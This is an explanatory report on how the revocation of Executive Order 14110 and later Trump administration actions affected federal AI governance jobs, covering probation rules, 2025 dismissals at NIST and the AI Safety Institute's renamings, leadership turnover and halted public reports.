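# Planning an AI governance career around changes of administration: lessons from the revocation of Executive Order 14110

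## What Executive Order 14110 set up and what its revocation ended

AI governance is the work of deciding how people and institutions may build and use artificial intelligence, and checking that they comply. In the US federal government, the people who do this work include scientists who design tests for AI models, lawyers who draft reporting rules, officials who oversee their own agency's use of AI, and buyers who write contract terms. Much of this work began or expanded under Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

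Anyone planning a career in AI governance faces policy volatility, the risk that a change of government, leader or priority will end or transform a policy job, however good the work is. Executive Order 14110 is a good case for studying that risk because the order, its revocation and the rules that replaced it are all public, so readers can compare them duty by duty.

### What Biden ordered

Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It contained over 100 requirements for agencies, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Most of the jobs discussed here came from four groups of those requirements.

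The order assigned testing and standards mainly to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI development, start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and set out procedures for red-teaming, a structured search for flaws in which testers often play the attacker. The Department of Energy had to build tools to check whether a model could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. As part of the same effort, the Biden administration placed the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to test advanced models.

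The reporting requirements for developers reached further into private companies than any other part of the order. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Under it, the Secretary of Commerce was to require companies building the most capable models to report their training plans, security measures and red-team test results. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

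Biden's order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 150 days to write guidance on the government's own use of AI. OMB is the White House budget office, and it also issues management rules to agencies. Under the guidance, every agency would name a chief AI officer, major agencies would also set up an AI governance board, and agencies would have to apply minimum safeguards wherever AI affected people's rights or safety. OMB also had to develop a way to bring AI contracts into line with the guidance, and to instruct agencies each year on how to report and publish their AI use cases, meaning each purpose for which an agency uses AI.

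The order's hiring provisions launched what became known as the AI Talent Surge, a drive to bring AI specialists into federal agencies to do this work. Biden told agencies to use fast hiring methods, including direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip some of the usual steps of competitive hiring.

The closing provisions of Executive Order 14110 were standard wording. They required agencies to carry out the order only as far as existing law and available funds allowed. The order also created no right that a person could enforce in court against the government, so a specialist who joined an agency because of it could not sue to keep its programmes running.

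### Orders and statutes

An executive order is a written directive from the president to the executive branch. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that the Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them. Presidents draw the authority for each order from the Constitution or from powers Congress has delegated to them. An order with a valid basis has the force of law until a president, Congress or a court undoes it.

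A president can undo an executive order with a signature. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces the history of a rule on the notices federal contractors had to give their workers about union membership. George H. W. Bush introduced it in April 1992, and Bill Clinton reversed it in February 1993. George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. The last three orders each came within about a month of a new president taking office.

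A statute is much harder to remove than an executive order. Both houses of Congress must pass a repeal bill, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. A president may interpret a statute narrowly or put little effort into carrying it out, but it remains law for the next administration. Congress can also make an order more durable by writing its text into a statute, as the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President’s Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* points out. Congress did not do this for Executive Order 14110 as a whole, although some of the order's duties were already based on statutes.

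Revoking an executive order does not by itself close an office or dismiss anyone. An office usually also rests on the department's statutory powers, money from Congress, and the department head's decision to organise staff that way. Its employees hold their posts under civil service law, so they still have their appointments and salaries after the revocation, though they may have no clear instructions. Bodies created by the order itself are the exception. Biden's order established a White House AI Council and a task force on AI hiring, and both lost their legal basis when it was revoked.

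An order to end something can also go unfulfilled long after it is signed. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Obama's order, in his first week as president, to begin closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, which was still open in 2024. Dismissals and closures need separate decisions by officials with the power to make them.

### The sequence of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in one line of Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The line is one of 78 in a list that also covers climate policy, COVID-19 and sanctions, and the text gives no reason specific to AI. Trump also told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, two White House offices, to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as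 appropriate. Agencies kept the powers they held by law.

Three days later, the White House issued Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy and gave senior advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It also ordered a review of actions taken under Biden's AI order and required agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new aim, within the limits of the law. OMB had 60 days to revise its two Biden-era memoranda on AI, M-24-10 on how agencies use it and M-24-18 on how they buy it.

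Neither text orders an agency to dismiss AI staff or close an AI office. The revocation called for a review of what agencies had done under the order, but it rescinded none of those actions immediately, and for some weeks staff worked under guidance issued under a revoked order. *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, slightly overstates the continuity when it says the repeal did not address those actions.

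### What lapsed and what survived

The clearest loss when the order was revoked on 20 January 2025 was the president's instruction that the Secretary of Commerce require developers to report. The Defense Production Act remained law, so a later president could order reporting under it again. The revocation also ended the White House council, the hiring task force and the general instruction to recruit AI specialists.

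NIST's work on standards had firmer ground under it. In July 2025, six months after the revocation, GAO still listed a risk management framework for trustworthy AI among the Commerce Department's duties. GAO found 94 current requirements of government-wide reach in five statutes, six executive orders and three OMB documents. All six orders were Trump's. (The 94 should not be set against the 100-odd requirements in Biden's order, since GAO was counting only those that were still current and affected the whole government.)

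Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that Trump's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) kept many structures for agencies' own use of AI, including chief AI officers, use-case inventories and procurement reforms. The two memoranda OMB issued on 3 April 2025, ten days after its deadline, confirm this. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) replaced M-24-10, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) replaced M-24-18.

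| Structure | Biden's order, October 2023 | OMB memoranda, April 2025 | Authority cited in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | One in every agency | Agencies must "retain or designate" one within 60 days | Executive Orders 13960 and 14179, both Trump's |
| AI governance boards | One in each major agency | Same, though an existing body may serve | The same two orders |
| Interagency council | OMB chairs it | OMB chairs it; it expires after five years unless OMB extends it | Principles in Executive Order 13960 |
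| Use-case inventories | Yearly, with publication | Yearly, with publication | Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 statute |
| Minimum safeguards | For AI that affects rights or safety | For "high-impact" AI | Executive Order 13960 |
| Procurement guidance | OMB to align AI contracts with its guidance | New rules for contracts from autumn 2025 | Advancing American AI Act |

The last column matters most for a career. A future president could not cancel the inventories by revoking an order, because Congress requires them. The AI in Government Act of 2020 also required OMB to issue a memorandum such as M-25-21, and agencies must keep filing compliance plans every two years until 2036, well past the next two presidential elections. This administration kept the chief AI officers, but OMB cited only executive orders as the basis for the post, so a later administration could easily drop it.

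Even where the title of chief AI officer survives, it may not be a separate job. OMB lets an agency give the role to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, if that person has significant AI expertise. *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025), a White House fact sheet on the new memoranda, describes chief AI officers as "change agents" and advocates for AI. They still oversee safeguards and maintain the inventory, but their first duty is now to promote adoption.

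Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, compared the members of the chief AI officers' council before and after the change of administration. They describe a move from a broad group with backgrounds in policy, science, law and budgeting towards one weighted more towards cybersecurity and operations, and they expect the new officers to be judged mainly on getting systems into use. They report that 89% of Trump-era members came from government jobs, against 19% of Biden-era members, but these figures aren't directly comparable. They coded Biden-era members by the job each held before joining the council and Trump-era members by current job, which for a serving chief AI officer is in government almost by definition. The membership lists are better evidence of change, since none of the 17 Biden-era names appears among the nine Trump-era ones,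 although some of the 17, such as Secretary of State Antony Blinken, would have left with Biden in any case.

It is harder to judge how far the safeguards survived in practice. Brookings matched more than 1,000 use cases across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. It found that 85% of the cases agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety kept an equivalent label under the new rules. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. But more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires. Someone in each agency is still responsible for supplying it, and many agencies evidently give that work too little staff, time or attention.

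Less than seventeen months after the revocation, government testing of private models also became a White House priority again, this time on a voluntary basis. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order requiring agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to models before release, according to a law firm's analysis, Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance on the tech* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the government may take up to 30 days over each assessment. On 29 September the White House followed with an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) also reports that the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI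 companies instead of regulating them. A specialist in enforcing compulsory reports would have had little to do under the new framework, but people who could evaluate models were again in demand.

### Kinds of federal job, and three ways to lose one

Whether a person could wait out those seventeen months inside government depended partly on the type of appointment.

A political appointee is chosen by an administration and normally leaves with it. A career civil servant serves under successive administrations, and an agency can ordinarily dismiss one only for cause or through a formal reduction in staff. A term appointment is a government job with a fixed end date. It may cover a fellowship or a project of a few years, and the agency need not renew it.

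Probation can apply to any of these types. It is a trial period at the start of a job, or in some cases after a promotion, during which an agency can dismiss the employee more easily. According to Brookings, it can last up to three years in some agencies. Many people who joined under Biden's order in 2024 were therefore still on probation when the administration changed.

A federal AI job can therefore disappear for at least three reasons, which are easy to confuse because they can all follow the same election.

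- **Withdrawn mandate:** the instruction that created the work is gone, as happened to developer reporting. The employee may keep the post and move to other duties.
- **Weak employment protection:** the agency can remove the person cheaply, even when the work continues and the new administration wants it done. This is the usual danger for probationary and term staff.
- **Dispute over leadership:** senior officials disagree about who should run an office, and someone loses the post although the office keeps its mandate and its budget.

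An applicant can ask about a programme's legal authority and the terms of an appointment before accepting an offer, since both are written down. A quarrel among senior officials is much harder to predict, and the heads of an office are the most exposed to it.

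## Who lost their jobs in 2025, and how terms of employment decided it

The AI Talent Surge did most of its hiring in 2024, so many of its recruits were still on probation when Trump took office. The new administration wanted people with their skills, but it could dismiss those on probation quickly, and agencies began doing so within weeks.

### How the Talent Surge hired

The AI and Tech Talent Task Force, set up under Biden's order, gave AI specialists a single application page for federal jobs, and officials also approached candidates directly, according to the task force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*. Some recruits came through existing programmes. The White House's *Growing the Commitment to Public Service in the Technology Ecosystem* (2024) lists the US Digital Corps (an early-career fellowship), the Presidential Innovation Fellows, and the US Digital Service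 (a White House team that had hired technologists for limited terms since the Obama years).

The government had hired more than 200 technologists this way by July 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts* (2024). By October, the White House reported 250 (Frazier, *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, 2025). The task force had projected 750 hires by September 2025, counting both AI specialists and "AI-enabling" staff, who included people who could train colleagues or advise on the legal side of AI misuse.

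Many of the recruits used AI to cut waiting times at Social Security, simplify tax filing and help veterans keep track of their medical care, according to *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025). Others worked on AI governance, helping to write policy on the government's own use of AI, but the totals don't separate the two groups. The retention figures below therefore describe federal AI technologists in general and may not hold for people who write rules or test models.

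### How the recruits left

On his first day in office, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk led for its first four months. Former officials told Bennett that DOGE dismissed hundreds of recent technology hires as part of a wider removal of federal employees on probation or term appointments.

US Digital Service staff lost their jobs in a different way, after Trump renamed the office the US DOGE Service and made it DOGE's home. In February 2025 the new management dismissed a third of the staff, and others resigned in protest, according to Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce*. Nextgov's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* reports that about 50 were still there in December, working on modernisation projects. The office formally survived, but specialists who had joined it to improve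 public services now worked for an organisation that was cutting those services.

Long service protects an employee against a quick individual dismissal, but it does not stop the government from closing the employee's office. In March 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, dismantled its technology consultancy, 18F, after Musk posted that the group had been "deleted". 18F had helped the tax authority build a free online filing service. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) points out that the year's cuts also removed technologists who had spent years getting agencies to modernise.

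### How many stayed

The main estimate of how many recruits remained in the federal government comes from Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter for the Talent Surge. She told Bennett in April 2025 that she had helped to hire about 250 AI experts and that about 10% of them were still there, which would be about 25 people. Quirarte knew the group well, but she had resigned 23 days into the new administration, and her figure is not a headcount. It also does not separate people whom agencies dismissed from those who resigned or reached the end of a term.

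Another figure in circulation, roughly 75 remaining out of 200, has no clear original source. The 200 is close to the count from July 2024, before the hiring had finished. The two figures may well describe different groups at different dates, so they are not evidence that the share remaining rose from 10% to 38%.

Quirarte's estimate may also have been too low. In July 2026 the US Digital Corps graduated its largest class so far (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The fellowship lasts two years, so that class probably joined in 2024, at the height of the surge, and some of its members evidently kept their fixed-term posts through 2025. *US Tech Force*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, puts the 2024 cohort at 70 fellows. If even half of them lasted until graduation, and if Quirarte counted them among her 250, then more than 25 of her recruits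 were still in government in April 2025.

### NIST: the plan and the outcome

NIST, home of the AI Safety Institute, is the most important case for AI governance, but press reports of planned cuts there are easy to mistake for reports of actual cuts. In February 2025, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* reported that the agency was preparing to dismiss 497 people. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff running programmes under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds semiconductor manufacturing and research. The report described the institute as "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) was more cautious, reporting that officials had not settled the scope of the cuts and that institute staff could be among those affected.

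NIST postponed its planned dismissals at the end of February, after a California judge ruled that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, had no authority to order other agencies to fire people. On 3 March, NIST dismissed 73 employees (Government Executive, 2025), about 15% of the number in the plan. All 73 were on probation, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices, and none were technical staff, according to Axios' *DOGE cuts NIST staff* (2025).

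There is no public count of how many of the 73 worked at the AI Safety Institute. If 42 worked in the CHIPS offices, the institute lost at most 31 people that day. The number could be higher, because Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) describes the same 42 as people hired under provisions of the CHIPS Act, which NIST could also use to recruit experts in other critical technologies. Still, if Axios is right that NIST spared its technical staff, the scientists who tested models at the institute kept their jobs on 3 March.

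NIST's workforce fell by 17% over the year, according to OPM data reported in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026). More than 700 people left in 2025, and the March dismissals accounted for only about a tenth of them. About 80 people took deferred resignation, an offer of several months' further pay to staff who agreed to leave. The data show no formal layoffs.

### What the courts restored

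On 13 March 2025, Judge James Bredar of the federal district court in Maryland ordered 18 agencies to temporarily reinstate dismissed probationary employees. The order covered NIST, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Commerce Moves to Reinstate Terminated Employees Per Court Order* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department reinstated its dismissed staff on 17 March but put them on administrative leave, so they were paid but did not return to work.

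This lasted less than four weeks. An appeals court suspended the Maryland ruling on 9 April, and the next day Commerce told the same people that their dismissals stood, effective from the original date. In September the appeals court ended the case. It held that the states lacked standing, meaning the right to bring the claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Lose Bid to Stop Trump Firing Probationary Workers* (2025).

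A second case, in California, helped a much smaller group. On 12 September 2025, Judge William Alsup ordered Commerce to move the effective date of the dismissals to 9 April or later. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Agency's Opposition to Appellant's Amended Motion for Class Certification* (2026), a filing in a related appeal, describes what followed. Under the new date, 47 people had completed their probation before the dismissal took effect, so they counted as established employees with a right of appeal. Starting in December 2025, Commerce cancelled their dismissals and offered each of them back pay and a choice between returning to work and a negotiated resignation. Thirty-seven agreed to return.

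Three of the 47 were at NIST. One returned to duty on 29 December 2025, almost ten months after the dismissals, and the other two resigned. Their colleagues who had started a few weeks later were not offered their jobs back.

### Short tenure or the wrong agenda?

The scale of the 2025 dismissals is evidence against the view that the administration generally removed people because they had worked on Biden's AI agenda. More than 24,000 people at 18 agencies lost their jobs in the same wave, including 7,613 at the Treasury and 5,714 at the Department of Agriculture, according to CBS News' *Court records show how many federal workers were fired and rehired*. Very few of them can have had anything to do with AI. Judge Bredar also found that agencies had dismissed people without assessing them individually, as Bloomberg Government's *Fired Workers at 18 Agencies Reinstated in Court Blow to Trump*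 (2025) reports, and without such assessments it would have been hard to single people out for the work they had done.

The administration also lost people it wanted. In its April 2025 memorandum on the use of AI, it told agencies to recruit candidates with experience building and running AI systems. Former officials complained to Bennett that agencies had just let such people go.

Short tenure doesn't fully explain the dismissals either. Commerce dismissed 791 of its roughly 9,000 probationary and trial-period employees, or about 9%, though it could easily have removed many more. Who was dismissed seems to have depended partly on the office. More than half of the people NIST dismissed worked on CHIPS, a Biden-era programme that the incoming Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had promised to review. Managers also kept people they needed. NIST held on to some CHIPS staff because money was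 still going out to companies, and Commerce took back 27 people for operational reasons before the Maryland order obliged it to take back the rest.

Ten days before the NIST dismissals, Frazier wrote that cuts at the AI Safety Institute would at least fit the new administration's priorities, since Biden had set it up to reduce AI risks. He thought losing CHIPS experts made much less sense for a president who wanted AI infrastructure built in America. But the CHIPS offices had the largest known share of the dismissals and the technical staff stayed, which is nearly the reverse of what a purge of AI safety staff would have produced.

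Most likely, short tenure determined whom an agency could remove within weeks, and the office's standing and immediate needs determined which of those people lost their jobs. The US Digital Service and 18F are exceptions, because the decision there was mainly about the organisation and only secondarily about its employees.

### The rules on probation now

The length of probation depends on the part of the civil service a job is in. In the competitive service, which covers most career posts, it normally lasts one year. In the excepted service, where agencies hire under special procedures, the equivalent trial period is two years for most people and one for those with veterans' preference. Agencies have used excepted appointments to hire technologists quickly, so technologists hired this way may wait two years for job security instead of one.

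Until that period ends, an employee has little recourse. When Commerce made its dismissals, a competitive-service probationer could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment cases, on only three grounds: discrimination over marital status, discrimination over party affiliation, and failure to follow the required procedure in a dismissal over something that happened before the appointment. Having worked on a policy that the new president opposed was not a ground for appeal. Excepted-service employees in their trial period had no similar right, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

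Under Executive Order 14284, which Trump signed in April 2025, a probationary employee's appointment lapses when probation ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person serves the public interest. Previously, an employee whose agency did nothing kept the job.

If someone starts a federal AI job on 1 March 2027, a one-year probation runs to the end of February 2028, almost eleven months before the next presidential inauguration on 20 January 2029. A two-year probation still has more than five weeks left on inauguration day, and officials of the new administration may decide whether to certify the appointment.

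| Start date | One-year probation ends | Two-year probation ends | On probation on 20 January 2029? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | 3 January 2028 | 3 January 2029 | No, in either case |
| 1 March 2027 | 29 February 2028 | 28 February 2029 | Only with two years |
| 1 March 2028 | 28 February 2029 | 28 February 2030 | Yes, in both cases |

A new recruit's probation can last longer than the contract states. Contracts at the National Science Foundation gave some staff a one-year probation, AIP reports. The foundation reclassified them after OPM issued a directive on 20 January 2025 asserting that excepted-service employees must serve two years. Long-serving government employees can also be on probation, because a promotion can restart it.

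### Schedule Policy/Career

Completing probation also protects some people less than it once did. On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered the creation of Schedule Policy/Career, a job category for career posts deemed to influence policy. People in these posts do not automatically leave with the president, but an agency can dismiss them without most of the usual procedure. The American Institute of Physics' news service has reported that thousands of civil servants who work on policy have lost job protections.

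Schedule Policy/Career matters for AI governance because whether a job belongs in it depends on the content of the work. An official who drafts rules on how agencies may use AI is a more obvious candidate than a scientist who tests models, even if the two joined on the same day. In the example above, the employee with one year's probation would have completed it by January 2029, but the new administration could still remove them quickly if their job was in Schedule Policy/Career.

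### Rehiring through the US Tech Force

In December 2025, nine months after the NIST dismissals, OPM launched the US Tech Force, a recruitment drive that aims to place about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, in agencies for up to two years. Technology companies can also lend the programme experienced managers, who take leave from their employers. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, conceded that the government probably had to hire back some of the skills it had lost, in a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *After slashing federal jobs, Trump administration ramps up hiring*.

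Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*, notes that the Biden administration had also used technology recruitment programmes and job postings shared between agencies. By November 2026 the Tech Force had about 500 engineers, half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is twice the 250 hires reported for the Talent Surge. But government has not necessarily regained what it lost, because a new early-career engineer is a poor substitute for someone who knows an agency's systems.

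The programme is also a better route into government technology than into AI governance. The projects listed at launch included putting AI into use, developing applications and modernising data, but not testing and monitoring advanced models. LawAI argues that this work would suit the programme too, and might attract stronger candidates.

Tech Force fellows hold excepted-service appointments of one or two years, and the agencies that employ them must fund their salaries. Because an appointment can be shorter than the ordinary two-year trial period, a fellow may serve the whole term without gaining the appeal rights of an established employee. LawAI has proposed that the president let fellows who finish the programme move into permanent posts without competing against the general public, as former Peace Corps volunteers can. Fellows who joined in 2026 should complete their terms before the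 next inauguration, but anyone who begins a two-year term after 20 January 2027 will still be serving it when the next president takes office.

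## How the AI Safety Institute's mission, name and leaders changed

The AI Safety Institute (AISI), NIST's unit for testing advanced AI models, has had three names in three years. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its present name, in autumn 2026. Its testing changed less than one might expect from the new names, but its leaders and how much the public could see of its results changed a good deal, mostly in 2026 and under a single president.

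### The institute under Biden

The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 at Biden's direction, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. In March 2024, its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said she wanted it to reduce the risks of AI models and to focus on watermarking, which labels AI-generated content so that people can tell it from the real thing, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. The institute also worked with allied governments on fair conditions for companies that operate across borders.

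OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with the institute on safety evaluations of their major models. These agreements were voluntary, so they did not depend on the compulsory reporting that ended when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Both companies still had a working relationship with the body in June 2026.

### The mission of June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first name change on 3 June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. The statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name, but many of the tasks it lists would have been familiar to existing staff.

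| Area of work | Under Biden | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Safety evaluations with OpenAI and Anthropic | Unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as cyber, biological and chemical ones |
| Relations with developers | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, with CAISI as industry's main contact in government |
| Guidance | Advice on reducing the risks of AI | Guidelines on security, and help with voluntary standards |
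| AI-generated content | Watermarking | Not listed |
| International work | Cooperation with allied governments | Resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology abroad, and securing US dominance of AI standards |
| Foreign AI systems | Not among Kelly's stated aims | Assessing adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors, and how widely other countries adopt them |

Scientists who tested whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon had much the same job after the announcement, but the work changed most for staff who dealt with other governments. Under Kelly, they had looked for common ground with allies. Now their task was to argue against those allies' rules where those rules burdened American companies, which someone who kept the post might not want to do.

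It is harder to tell whether NIST has stopped working on watermarking, because its absence from a press release does not prove that the work ended. Congress may yet ask for more. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill that would direct NIST to support research and standards on the origin of digital content, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

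CAISI stayed within NIST and would continue to work with the agency's other AI programmes, according to slides that NIST (2025) prepared for its outside advisory committee a week after the announcement.

CAISI's new work on foreign systems soon produced some of its most visible results, including an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and another, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. In a letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) praised this research for exposing serious security vulnerabilities in the company's models. Under the 2025 mission, a specialist in model security could do work that the new administration's supporters valued and that other researchers could read.

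### Two directors between April and July 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He was gone within days, and there are two accounts of how he left.

Ian Duncan of the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had pushed Burns out after four days in the job. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell that the department had thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and decided to go in a different direction. Her sources said the decision came while he was still going through onboarding. In both accounts Burns was chosen and lost the post almost at once, but they differ on who made the decision and whether he had really started.

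The reported reason was his connection with Anthropic, as Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also says. Commerce did not confirm this, but the timing makes it plausible. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". However, Mitchell notes a report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was using the company's new Mythos Preview model at the time.

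If the reports are right, Burns lost the post because of a dispute between his former employer and the government. The technical background that clearly qualified him to test advanced models came from that same company. CAISI's mandate had not changed, and Commerce filled the post immediately.

The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*. The department had not mentioned this in April, when its spokesman told Mitchell that Fall would be the "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. Fall may have agreed to serve only briefly, but outsiders had no way to know that.

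Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director. He had been director of NIST for less than a month and kept that job. Commerce expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but the post was still open in November.

### The halt to public reports

CAISI stopped publishing between the two departures, after Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on voluntary access to models. The order also told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. It let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Lutnick's 2025 statement had assigned CAISI only unclassified evaluations, so the most sensitive part of the new testing went to other agencies.

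A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story. The Journal linked the decision to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It expected CAISI to continue its evaluations internally and with other agencies. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

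There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model could help attackers may itself help them, and a tester can often warn the developer privately. But the reported pause covered public reports on model reviews in general, and Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who supported a larger role for the NSA, thought it went too far. In his letter of 26 June, he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and American companies.

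Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI, received a copy. Budd evidently thought the decision was up to the White House.

The pause was still in force five months later. Scientists at CAISI could keep testing models, but they could no longer show future employers or fellow researchers new public reports of their findings. A salary does not make up for that loss, which is greater for a specialist who hopes to move later to a university or research organisation than for one who plans to stay in national security work, where secrecy is normal.

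### A second new name and a line to the White House

The second name change probably had little to do with the body's performance. Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). NIST's general web page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), used the new term by 30 September, and the name CAISSI was in use by 12 October.

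The more important change that autumn was in who would direct the staff. On 12 October the news website The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters summarised the report in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the leadership needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the body. That would have been around April, the month Commerce chose Burns and then replaced him with Fall.

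The White House was itself divided over who led on AI. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI "czar". Clayton's new task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). Its findings are therefore due in early 2027 and could change the arrangements again.

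In November the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. The evidence for the arrangement is therefore weaker than the evidence for the directors' departures, although the October report of a planned move lends it some support.

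Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings on cybersecurity or biological weapons to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the AP that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Others expect that being closer to the president will bring CAISSI more prominence and possibly more money.

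There is some reason to hope that CAISI will get more money. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Kratsios, one of the two men who would oversee the officials moving to the White House, has told lawmakers that the body would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But Congress sets the budget, so the White House can only request an increase.

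The critics' fear is harder to test, largely because CAISI no longer publishes reports. When it did, other researchers could examine a DeepSeek evaluation and dispute it. If an official softened a finding today, few people outside government could notice. Publishing again would answer much of the criticism, even if the staff still reported to the White House.

### Who was exposed to the changes

The technical work continued after the change of president, and in October 2026 CAISI still had a role in the administration's framework for testing advanced models before release. The AP mentions staff departures but gives no number.

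The position of director was much less secure. Burns and Fall both left under the president whose administration had selected them, while the White House was taking more interest in testing models. An applicant who looked only at the election calendar would have thought April 2026 a safe time to take the job, because the next inauguration was almost three years away. The applicant would have done better to ask who appointed the director, who else claimed authority over the office, and how the White House regarded the candidate's former employers.

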